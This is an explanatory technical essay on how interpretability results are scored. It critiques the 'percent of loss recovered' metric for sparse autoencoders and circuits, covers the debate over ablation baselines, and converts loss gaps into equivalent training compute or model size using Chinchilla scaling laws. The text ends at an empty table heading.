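# Expressing the unexplained loss of an interpretability result as missing compute or a smaller model

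## How researchers measure what an explanation leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers propose an account of what some parts of a language model do, then test it by running the model with only the explained parts working. If the account is good, the stripped-down model should predict text almost as well as the original. Researchers usually report the result as the percentage of the original's performance "recovered". A few instead report how much training compute (the arithmetic used to train a model) or how small a model would give equally good predictions. Both kinds of report are based on the model's loss.

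### Cross-entropy loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model step by step so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow in real text. These adjustments reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) define as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true next word.

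If the next token in a text is "mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the model gave it only 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right token, and it rises without limit as the probability given to that token nears zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model's loss is the average over a large number of tokens, and lower is better. Because the loss is logarithmic, equal differences in loss correspond to equal ratios of probability. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the right token about 10 percent more probability, on a geometric average.

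*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the losses of nine openly available models, which range from 2.51 nats for Qwen-2.5-7B to 4.54 for the far smaller Pythia-70M. Comparisons between model families are rough because different families split the same text into different tokens. For comparison, assigning equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,277 would give a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.8 nats, on each prediction.

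### Three kinds of explanation, and how to run them

An explanation makes no predictions of its own, so it has no loss. To measure a loss for it, a researcher builds a replacement model, which is the original model run with some or all of its internals swapped for what they would be if the explanation were right. These internals include weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training fixes. They also include activations, which are the numbers the model's layers compute for each input text. Explanations differ in which of these they cover.

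A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that a researcher claims is enough to carry out a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe it as a small graph inside the larger graph of everything the model computes. Its nodes are units such as single neurons, and its edges represent the influence of one unit on another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a very small example. They trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, then looked for the parts that decide whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit they found has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer detects the opening quote and its type, and a later component copies the type to the place where the string must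 end. For the replacement model, they froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation and measured the loss on that task. When they instead disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on the task collapsed. Both tests cover only this task, and the circuit is not meant to explain anything else the model does.

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations without reference to a particular behaviour. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) writes the activation **x** as approximately **x**₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ, where **x**₀ is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is a dictionary item, and most of the coefficients *f*ᵢ are zero on any given input. The main experiments in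 *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) use activations of 512 numbers from Pythia-70M, a dictionary of 4,096 items, and at most 64 items at a time. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to something a person can name. To build the replacement model, the researcher runs the original up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation there with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. This tests whether the dictionary keeps the information that later layers use, but it doesn't explain how they use it, because those layers are unchanged.

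Transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, imitate a layer's computation by predicting its output from its input. Here the term "replacement model" has a second use that can mislead. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a full replacement model substitutes the transcoder's output at every layer, while a local one also adds back the transcoder's error, which preserves the original output. The local version has no loss gap to measure on the input for which the researcher built it, because the added error contains whatever the transcoder missed.

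A parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into simpler pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. They allowed for 38,912 of these pieces, of which about 10,000 had any effect and, on average, 205 mattered at any one token. The claim is that the pieces add up to the original weights, that the network needs only a few of them on any input, and that switching off the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output. Alongside the decomposition, the researchers train a second network to estimate how much each piece matters at each token.

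Bushnaq and colleagues build the replacement model by multiplying each piece of the weights by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and running the network on the result. Their original model has a loss of 2.71 nats. The loss is 2.72 when every mask is set to 1 and the small remainder that the pieces don't capture is left out. It is 3.02 when only the pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 are turned on. A single decomposition therefore yields several replacement models, and a loss figure means little unless the reader knows which masks were used.

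### The loss gap and the percentage

The loss gap is the replacement model's loss minus the original model's loss. In the decomposition just described, it ranges from 0.01 to 0.31 nats. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls it "splice cost" and reports values for ordinary sparse autoencoders from 0.08 nats in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 nats in Pythia-6.9B.

A gap in nats is honest but hard to judge. Is 0.24 a lot? The common answer is to compare the gap with the damage from having no explanation at all. That takes one more model, the baseline, which somebody has damaged on purpose or which never had any information, and whose loss counts as zero percent recovered. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the formula, which they took over from earlier work on sparse autoencoders by Bricken and colleagues:

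$$\text{percent recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{replacement}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each *L* is an average cross-entropy loss on the same text. In their version, the baseline is the original model with the activation at the autoencoder's site set to zero. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0 percent, and one that reproduces its input exactly scores 100 percent.

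Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats, the replacement 2.8 and the baseline 10.0. The loss gap is 0.8 nats, a tenth of the 8.0 nats between the original and the baseline, so the percent recovered is 90.

Work on circuits uses the same construction, sometimes with another quantity in place of loss. Arora and colleagues, for instance, test whether a model picks the correct form of a verb by measuring how much higher it scores that form than the wrong one. They compare the circuit's result with that of a model with every node disabled, and call the ratio faithfulness.

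The percentage can fall below zero if the replacement model does worse than the baseline, and it can exceed 100 if the replacement does better than the original model. The formula also doesn't account for the size of the explanation. A dictionary that may use more items on each input will usually recover more, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the average number of active items next to the percentage.

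### The choice of baseline

Researchers measure the original model's loss and the replacement's, but they choose the baseline from several in use. Most of these baselines are forms of ablation, which means deliberately disabling part of the model.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the activation to zero | All it carried about the input, and its usual average level too |
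| Mean ablation | Sets the activation to its average over a dataset | All variation from one input to the next |
| Resampling | Inserts the activation from another input, picked at random | The tie to the present input; the inserted value is realistic but belongs to other text |
| Optimal constant | Sets the activation to whichever fixed value gives the lowest loss | All variation from one input to the next, with as little other damage as possible |
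| Shuffled labels | Leaves the model alone but scores its predictions against the wrong tokens | The match between prediction and text |
| Uniform guessing | Gives every token the same probability | Everything, including the knowledge that some tokens are common |

Replacing an activation with zero, its mean or the optimal constant removes the same information, since a fixed value cannot carry information about the input, but the resulting losses differ. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the difference by separating two kinds of harm. "Deletion" is the loss of the information about the input that the activation carried to later layers. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the inserted value itself, which may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training. The optimal constant gives the lowest loss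 of any replacement that ignores the input, so any extra loss from another such replacement must be due to spoofing.

Li and Janson found that this addition is large. They ablated the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the gap under the optimal constant was 11 percent of the gap under zero ablation and 33 percent of the gap under mean ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. These ratios are for single components on a narrow task, and Li and Janson measured loss against the full model's own predictions instead of the true text. The ratios therefore do not apply directly to a whole layer on general text, though the mechanism should.

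Ablation can also understate a component's importance. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, describes a toy model that normally relies on one component but has learned to use a backup when that component outputs zero. Setting the component to zero activates the backup, so performance barely drops and the component looks unimportant. Replacing its activation with one from other text would not activate the backup, so the loss would rise.

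Causal scrubbing calculates the percentage of loss recovered using shuffled labels as its baseline. Shuffling leaves the model as confident as before but scores its predictions against the wrong text, so the loss is higher than that of a guesser who has no information and is suitably uncertain. In an appendix, Causal Scrubbing calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an arithmetic aid for comparing hypotheses.

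Zero ablation is still in regular use. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, report both the loss recovered against this baseline and the gap in nats for three language models. In their table, one publicly released autoencoder for GPT-2 small has a gap of 0.142 nats and a score of 98.6 percent. Dividing the gap by the missing 1.4 percent puts the baseline's loss about 10 nats above the original model's. *Aligned Training* (2026) and Mendoza-Smith also define recovered loss with zeroed activations as the floor. Mendoza-Smith's abstract reports that a heavily compressed dictionary for Qwen2.5-3B keeps 84 percent of the loss recovered by an uncompressed one, a percentage of a percentage that is one step further from the raw measurement. One commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of brief research notes, complains that this baseline gives "misleadingly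 big numbers".

### Ninety percent of what?

The formula gives equal weight to every nat between the baseline and the original, but in training, later nats take more compute to remove than earlier ones. As training compute grows, a model's loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, along a curve smooth enough for developers to forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. The 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues had already reached 3.02 nats after 8 percent of its training compute, and the other 92 percent lowered the loss by another 0.31 nats. Size has a similar effect. In the list of nine models, the loss of the Pythia family falls from 4.54 nats at 70 million parameters to 2.97 at 6.9 billion, a drop of about 1.6 nats for roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

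In the invented case, the replacement model's loss was 0.8 nats higher than the original's, so on a geometric average it gave the true next token about 45 percent of the probability that the original gave. It scored 90 percent because the baseline's loss was 8 nats higher than the original's. With a baseline loss of 4.0 nats, only 2 nats higher than the original's, the same replacement model would have scored 60 percent. The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the original the replacement closes, and the baseline is a model that nobody would train or use. It is unclear whether the replacement also captures 90 percent of anything that the original model learned.

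## Why a high percentage recovered can describe a weak model

The objection to percent recovered runs as follows:

1. The baseline predicts text far worse than any model that somebody would use.
2. The first nats of improvement over such a baseline are cheap, because simple facts about which tokens are common supply them.
3. A crude predictor therefore already scores high.
4. So a high score does not show that the explanation covers whatever makes the original model capable.

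A high score is compatible with a weak replacement model, but some high-scoring replacements are good. For example, one autoencoder that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B scores 99.8 percent and has a loss gap of only 0.03 nats.

### How bad the baseline is

In an appendix, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the three losses behind each of their percentages. Many of their autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from each layer of the model to the next. Pythia-2.8B normally has a loss of 1.97 nats on their text. When they set its residual stream to zero at layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28, the loss rose to 13.0, 10.7, 11.7, 10.5 and 27.9 nats, respectively. Uniform guessing would give about 10.8 nats, so the baseline is worse than uniform guessing at three of the five layers, and much worse at layer 28.

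One of the autoencoders at layer 16 scores 90.2 percent. Its replacement model has a loss of 2.93 nats, 0.96 more than the original, so on a geometric average it gives the right token about 38 percent of the probability that the original gives. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a report on the chip maker Cerebras's family of open models, lists losses on a common test set of 1.72 nats for Pythia-2.8B and 2.61 for a model with 111 million parameters, a difference of 0.89. The two papers measured loss on different text, so the comparison is rough, but splicing in this autoencoder appears to raise Pythia's loss about as much as shrinking the model to a twenty-fifth of its size.

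Scores from different places in a model are even harder to compare. The table also includes autoencoders for the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately.

| Model and site | Original loss | Loss with site zeroed | Loss with autoencoder | Loss gap | Percent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 13 | 2.543 | 30.359 | 3.195 | 0.652 | 97.7 |
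| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 13 | 2.543 | 2.588 | 2.556 | 0.013 | 71.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream, layer 16 | 1.970 | 11.682 | 2.925 | 0.955 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 1.970 | 2.010 | 1.984 | 0.014 | 65.9 |

In Gemma-7B, the residual stream autoencoder scores higher than the MLP autoencoder, at 97.7 percent, but damages the model's predictions fifty times as much. Zeroing one MLP does little harm because the rest of the network still works, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed. Much of the 97.7 percent therefore reflects how destructive the zeroing was.

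### What the first nats buy

Early in training, a small amount of compute lowers a model's loss a lot. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives the loss of Pythia-160M at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It was 11.04 nats after 2 steps, 8.19 after 128, 5.43 after 1,000 and 4.71 after 2,000. A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps, which is the last checkpoint examined in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). The first 1,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of training, therefore removed 5.6 nats, while the next 1,000 removed 0.7. For the smaller Pythia-70M, doubling training from 4,000 to 8,000 steps removed only 0.13 nats.

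The same checkpoints were scored on BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. Guessing gets 50 percent right. At step 128, Pythia-160M's loss had already fallen by 2.9 nats, but its score was 50.8 percent, within the margin of error of chance. The score rose to 64.7 percent at step 1,000 and 71.6 percent at step 2,000.

Early in training, language models mostly learn word counts. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models' predictions first approach the overall frequency of each token (unigram statistics), then the frequency of each token given the one before it (bigram statistics), and only later become subtler. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a small transformer took about 900 steps to come within 0.3 nats of a perfect match to the bigram statistics.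 *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examined the internals of Pythia models instead of their predictions, and found that a single direction in the model's internal space comes to encode the unigram frequencies within a few thousand steps. No such direction exists before training.

These findings show that early models resemble frequency tables, but the resemblance could have other causes. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They counted tokens and pairs of tokens in the Pile, the large text collection on which Pythia was trained, and generated random sequences with the same frequencies but no other structure. Then they measured Pythia's loss on these sequences at each checkpoint. The loss reached a low between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models' predictions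 had begun to depend on structure that the sequences lacked. In most models the loss fell again later, when they became able to infer a sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens. For a short time early in training, then, token and pair frequencies account for much of what the models have learned.

### How far counting gets

Dmitry Vaintrob turned this into an argument about interpretability in *Dmitry's Koan*, a January 2025 post. He writes that tracking sequences of up to three or four tokens explains "almost all" of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model. A personal computer can tabulate these statistics, called n-grams, without training any network. But the table doesn't explain how Llama works, and Vaintrob adds that it predicts text worse than GPT-1 or even a much smaller transformer. He argues that an explanation means little until its author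 states how precisely it is supposed to match the model. In a footnote, he says that some papers claim excellent recovery while explaining less than bigram statistics would, though he names none of them and calls such cases rare.

To check the claim about n-grams, we can use the entropies that Belrose and colleagues computed for the Pile's unigram and bigram distributions, which are 2.89 and 2.04 bits per byte. These are the losses of predictors that use only the exact unigram or bigram frequencies. Converting them to nats per token, the unit of the model losses, requires an assumed average token length. At 3.5 bytes per token, they are about 7.0 and 4.9 nats per token. The table below compares them with models from *Cerebras-GPT*, whose losses are also for the Pile, with a tokenizer of almost the same vocabulary size. Uniform guessing is the baseline, and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20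 billion parameters, takes the place of the original model.

| Predictor | Loss, nats per token | Percent recovered | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.8 | 0 | |
| Unigram frequencies | about 7.0 | about 41 | |
| Bigram frequencies | about 4.9 | about 63 | |
| Cerebras-GPT, 111M parameters | 2.61 | 88.3 | 31.5 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 1.3B | 2.00 | 94.9 | 41.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 2.7B | 1.83 | 96.6 | 46.2 |
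| Cerebras-GPT, 6.7B | 1.70 | 98.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 1.52 | 100 | 58.4 |

Bigram frequencies cover a majority of the distance. The share would be 71 percent with tokens of 3 bytes and 56 percent with tokens of 4, so it depends on the assumed token length but stays above half. "Almost all" is too strong for bigrams, but Vaintrob was writing about sequences of three or four tokens. Two smaller comparisons use longer sequences. On LibriSpeech, a standard corpus for speech recognition, *Long-span language modeling for speech recognition* (2019) reports losses equivalent to 5.00 nats for a 4-gram model and 4.18 for a recurrent neural network. On speech addressed to children, *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports 3.19 nats for a 5-gram model and 2.98 for transformers. If the vocabulary has between 10,000 and 200,000 entries, the n-gram models cover 84 to 90 percent of the distance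 from uniform guessing to the neural models in the first comparison and about 97 percent in the second.

Those neural networks are weak compared with Llama, however. An n-gram table scores lower when measured against a better model, because the better model's extra nats all add to the loss the table leaves unrecovered. Vaintrob's claim is correct if it is read as "most of the loss". It is uncertain how close a 4-gram table comes to "almost all" for a strong model, and the answer also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were as bad as Pythia-2.8B with its residual stream zeroed at layer 28, bigram frequencies alone would score about 87 percent.

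The small neural models are better evidence than the n-grams, and their figures need no assumption about token length. The 111-million-parameter model recovers 88 percent of GPT-NeoX's loss, but it averages only 31.5 percent on seven tests of reading and common-sense reasoning, where random answers would average about 29 percent. It correctly predicts the last word of a passage 19 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-NeoX. The 2.7-billion-parameter model recovers almost 97 percent of the loss and was trained with less than 2 percent of GPT-NeoX's compute.

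### GPT-2 as an explanation of GPT-4

The best-known version of the objection predates Vaintrob's post. Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their work on gated autoencoders on 25 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In the comments, a user named leogao, who mentioned doing related work at OpenAI, asked why anyone should expect zero ablation to be the right baseline. In leogao's experiments, zero ablation completely destroyed the loss, so it was unclear whether 90 percent recovered meant much. Leogao wrote that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, "probably recovers 90% of the loss of GPT-4" on this measure, but obviously explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do.

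The 90 percent figure is a conjecture. The comment gives no loss for either model, and the figure is neither right nor wrong until someone chooses a baseline. By the formula, GPT-2 recovers 90 percent of GPT-4's loss exactly when the gap between the baseline's loss and GPT-4's is ten times the gap between GPT-2's and GPT-4's. If GPT-2's loss is 1 nat higher than GPT-4's, the baseline's loss has to be 10 nats higher than GPT-4's.

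The gap between the two is probably larger than the 0.48 nats between the 1.3-billion-parameter Cerebras model and GPT-NeoX, since that Cerebras model is close in size to the largest GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX is much weaker than GPT-4. The next table shows results for three possible gaps. The baselines come from the Pythia and Pile figures above, so they only suggest what one might find in GPT-4.

| Baseline | Nats above the strong model | Score if the gap is 0.5 nats | 1.0 nats | 1.5 nats |
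|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream zeroed, layer 28 | 25.9 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Residual stream zeroed, layer 16 | 9.7 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Unigram frequencies | 5.5 | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| Bigram frequencies | 3.4 | 85% | 71% | 56% |
| One MLP zeroed, layer 16 | 0.04 | −1,150% | −2,400% | −3,650% |

If the gap is about 1 nat and the baseline is a typical zeroed residual stream, leogao's 90 percent is a reasonable guess. But the same pair of models could score 98 percent or thousands of percent below zero, depending on which part of GPT-4 the researcher zeroed.

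GPT-2 is a separate network that contains no information about how GPT-4 works, so it doesn't explain GPT-4. If it can still score 90 percent, a high score alone is not enough to show that an autoencoder's dictionary has captured a model's internals. That takes other evidence, for example that the dictionary reconstructs the model's own activations using only a few items at a time.

### The counter-proposal and its critics

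In place of the percentage, leogao suggested "the equivalent compute efficiency hit". Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's authors, took this to mean measuring a language model's loss with the autoencoder spliced in, then asking how much less compute it would take to train a different language model to the same loss. This is the idea behind pretraining compute recovered, which OpenAI researchers later reported for an autoencoder trained on GPT-4. On this scale, the easiest nats to gain count for little, because a model that gains only those needs very little compute to train.

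Neel Nanda, another co-author, called zero ablation "pretty sketchy" but argued that the choice made no difference to their paper, which compares two kinds of autoencoder. He is right about the ranking. At a given site in a given model, the original's loss and the baseline's are both fixed, so the percentage falls linearly as the loss gap grows, and any baseline that is worse than the original ranks the autoencoders in the same order. But his defence doesn't cover the size of the difference, which the percentages obscure. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, for instance, Rajamanoharan and colleagues have an ordinary autoencoder and a gated one that both use about 28 items per token. Their scores of 97.2 and 98.5 percent look close, but their loss gaps are 0.49 and 0.25 nats, so the gated one adds only about half as much loss.

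Nanda preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream, where zeros do the most harm. This would help, but only to a limited extent, because a baseline of this kind puts the same values into the residual stream at every position, and the later layers then make the same prediction everywhere. The best such prediction is the overall frequency of each token, so no fixed value, whether zero, the mean or the optimal constant, can bring the loss below that of unigram frequencies. On the Pile that is about 7.0 nats, if tokens average 3.5 bytes. Moving the baseline there from uniform guessing would cut the score of bigram frequencies from 63 percent to 38, but the 111-million-parameter model would still score 80 percent. A better baseline removes the credit an explanation gets for avoiding absurd predictions, but the percentage still gives every remaining nat equal weight.

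Mean ablation also has practical problems. Conmy pointed out that the researcher must choose the data over which to take the mean, while zero ablation requires no such choice. He and his colleagues had kept zero ablation mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. Replacing the activation with its mean also slightly improved the model's predictions at one site in their results, the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. With that mean as the baseline, the formula's denominator would be negative and the percentage would be meaningless.

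The objections to the compute measure were mostly about how hard it is to calculate. Nanda thought it would be nice to have but that it would be "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough" (scaling laws are fitted curves that relate loss to compute). Conmy noted that nobody can calculate the figure from the autoencoder and its model alone, because it also depends on facts about smaller language models. leogao answered that the smaller models take little compute to train compared with the big one, and that many model series already include them. That seems a sufficient answer for series such as Pythia, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It is less helpful to an outside researcher studying a model released without smaller versions.

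Nanda's worry about precision is more serious, though only for some explanations. *Cerebras-GPT* reports that training the same model twice with different random seeds changes the loss by around 0.35 percent, and that the ordinary Cerebras models scatter around their fitted curve by 0.66 percent. At a loss of 2 nats, those are 0.007 and 0.013 nats. The residual-stream autoencoders in the first table have gaps at least fifty times larger than that, so the noise hardly matters for them. The MLP autoencoders have gaps of 0.013 and 0.014 nats, which are too small to reliably distinguish the replacement model from the original using a scaling law.

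Conmy also argued that the compute measure would not carry over well between sites, because splicing an autoencoder into an attention layer hardly affects the loss, while an MLP autoencoder affects it more and a residual-stream one most. In leogao's view, any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy then edited his comment to say that his point was probably wrong, as one could always rescale the compute figure to get something like "compute efficiency recovered". He was right to withdraw it, since the Gemma-7B scores show that the percentage doesn't carry over between sites either. But to rescale the figure, the researcher would have to divide by the harm done when each site is disabled, which would bring back the choice of baseline that the compute measure was meant to avoid. Conmy did not withdraw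 his overall verdict that the new measure would be a useful but expensive alternative to loss recovered and not a replacement for it.

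## Converting a loss gap into a fraction of compute or of model size

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed the compute measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It requires a reference curve that relates loss to compute. Bushnaq and colleagues use the original model's own training curve, but a fitted scaling law can be used instead. A scaling law is a formula, so it gives an answer for any loss gap, and readers can see what the answer depends on.

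### The formula

The simplest scaling law with a floor relates a model's loss *L* to its training compute *C*:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute a developer used. The rest is the reducible loss. *K* sets its size, and the exponent γ sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

Suppose the original model used compute *C*₁ and reached the loss *L*₁. Its reducible loss, *R*, is then

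$$R = L_1 - E = K\,C_1^{-\gamma}$$

The replacement model's loss is higher by the loss gap *d*, so its reducible loss is *R* + *d*. An ordinary model with the same loss would have used some smaller amount of compute, *C*₂, where

$$R + d = K\,C_2^{-\gamma}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *K*, and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives the conversion:

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(1 + \frac{d}{R}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

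The equivalent compute doesn't depend on the baseline, only on the exponent and the loss gap as a share of the original model's reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.154, the value used below, a gap of 11 percent of the reducible loss halves the equivalent compute, and a gap of 42 percent cuts it to a tenth.

Researchers outside interpretability use the same inversion. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) trains models on data in which some documents recur many times, then estimates how much compute would have reached the same loss without repetition. At the most harmful repeat counts, repetition raised the loss by only a few percent but wasted 19 to 33 percent of the compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio to measure how thoroughly a capability has been removed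 from a model, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare training algorithms.

### Where the exponent comes from

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their law is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that they built to test it. It has separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

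$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is that added by training on finite data. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To turn this into a relation between loss and compute, one has to decide how a developer would split a compute budget between size and data. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget allows a larger model only if it sees fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the minimisation. Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

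$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, then, the size penalty and the data penalty stay in a fixed proportion. With the values above, size accounts for 45 percent of the reducible loss and data for 55 percent, at any budget. The best size grows as *C* to the power β/(α + β), so both penalties shrink as *C* to the power −αβ/(α + β). This is the exponent in the simple law:

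$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.154$$

Doubling compute therefore removes about a tenth of the remaining reducible loss. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the same expression for the exponent.

### What a given percentage is worth

The percent recovered can now be translated. If *r* is the percentage written as a fraction and *L*₀ is the baseline's loss, rearranging the definition gives *d* = (1 − *r*)(*L*₀ − *L*₁), and so

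$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(1 + \frac{(1-r)(L_0 - L_1)}{L_1 - E}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The next table applies this to an original model with a loss of 2.00 nats, of which 0.31 is reducible. Under the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues, a compute-optimal model with that loss has about 15 billion parameters and is trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²³ operations. The baseline is uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.82 nats.

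| Percent recovered | Loss gap, nats | Replacement's loss | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.882 | 2.88 | 0.016% |
| 95 | 0.441 | 2.44 | 0.31% |
| 98 | 0.176 | 2.18 | 5.3% |
| 99 | 0.088 | 2.09 | 20% |
| 99.5 | 0.044 | 2.04 | 42% |
| 99.9 | 0.009 | 2.01 | 83% |

An explanation that recovers 90 percent of the loss gives a replacement model equivalent to one trained with about 1/6,400 of the original's compute. To match a model trained with half the original's compute, it has to recover 99.6 percent. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds more equivalent compute than going from 0 to 99 percent.

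The translation depends on the baseline even though the compute fraction doesn't. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives the loss from uniform guessing as 10.37 nats for the 32,000-token vocabulary that Hoffmann and colleagues used. With that baseline, 98 percent corresponds to 6.0 percent of the compute instead of 5.3. If the baseline's loss were 25.9 nats above the original's, as it was for Pythia-2.8B with its residual stream zeroed at layer 28, 98 percent would correspond to 0.17 percent of the compute.

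The low rows are less reliable than the high ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. The row for 90 percent falls near the bottom of this range, at about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. They report that their law fits worst below 10²¹, which affects the rows for both 90 and 95 percent. A score of 80 percent would correspond to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a tenth of the smallest budget. The law also has to be extrapolated upward for the original model, which needs nearly forty times the largest budget.

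The law also has the wrong shape at very low scores. A model that guesses uniformly needs no training, so zero percent recovered should equal zero compute, but the formula gives about three ten-billionths of the original model's compute. Bryant and Liu point out that in the Chinchilla law the loss rises without limit as data shrink, and they propose a law in which it instead levels off at the loss of a model that has learned nothing. If the exponent stayed the same and overfitting were negligible, their law would multiply each compute fraction in the table by *r* to the power 1/γ. That would halve the figure for 90 percent recovered, to 0.008 percent, but only lower the figure for 98 percent from 5.3 to 4.7 percent. These figures are rough, because refitting the law would also change the exponent. Still, the choice of shape matters little for an explanation that recovers 98 percent or more,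 but a great deal for one that recovers 80 percent.

### Two definitions of equivalent model size

We can also express the replacement model's loss as the number of parameters in a smaller model with the same loss. This requires a rule for how much data the smaller model is trained on, and two rules are natural.

One is to give the smaller model the same training data as the original. The data penalty is then the same for both models and cancels, so the whole loss gap has to come from the size penalty. Writing *S* for the original's size penalty, *A*/*N*₁^α, the equivalent size *N*₂ satisfies

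$$\frac{A}{N_2^{\alpha}} = S + d \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{N_2}{N_1} = \left(1 + \frac{d}{S}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The other rule is to let the data shrink along with the model, in the proportion that makes the best use of the smaller budget. The best size grows as *C* to the power β/(α + β). Raising the compute fraction to that power gives

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \left(1 + \frac{d}{R}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

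For a compute-optimal original, the two expressions differ only in what the gap is divided by. *S* is smaller than *R* (0.14 nats against 0.31 in the worked case), so the fixed-data rule always gives a smaller equivalent model. A small model trained on the large model's data predicts better than a model of the same size trained on less data, so it must be smaller to predict as badly as the replacement.

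| Percent recovered | Share of compute | Share of parameters, data scaled | Share of parameters, data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
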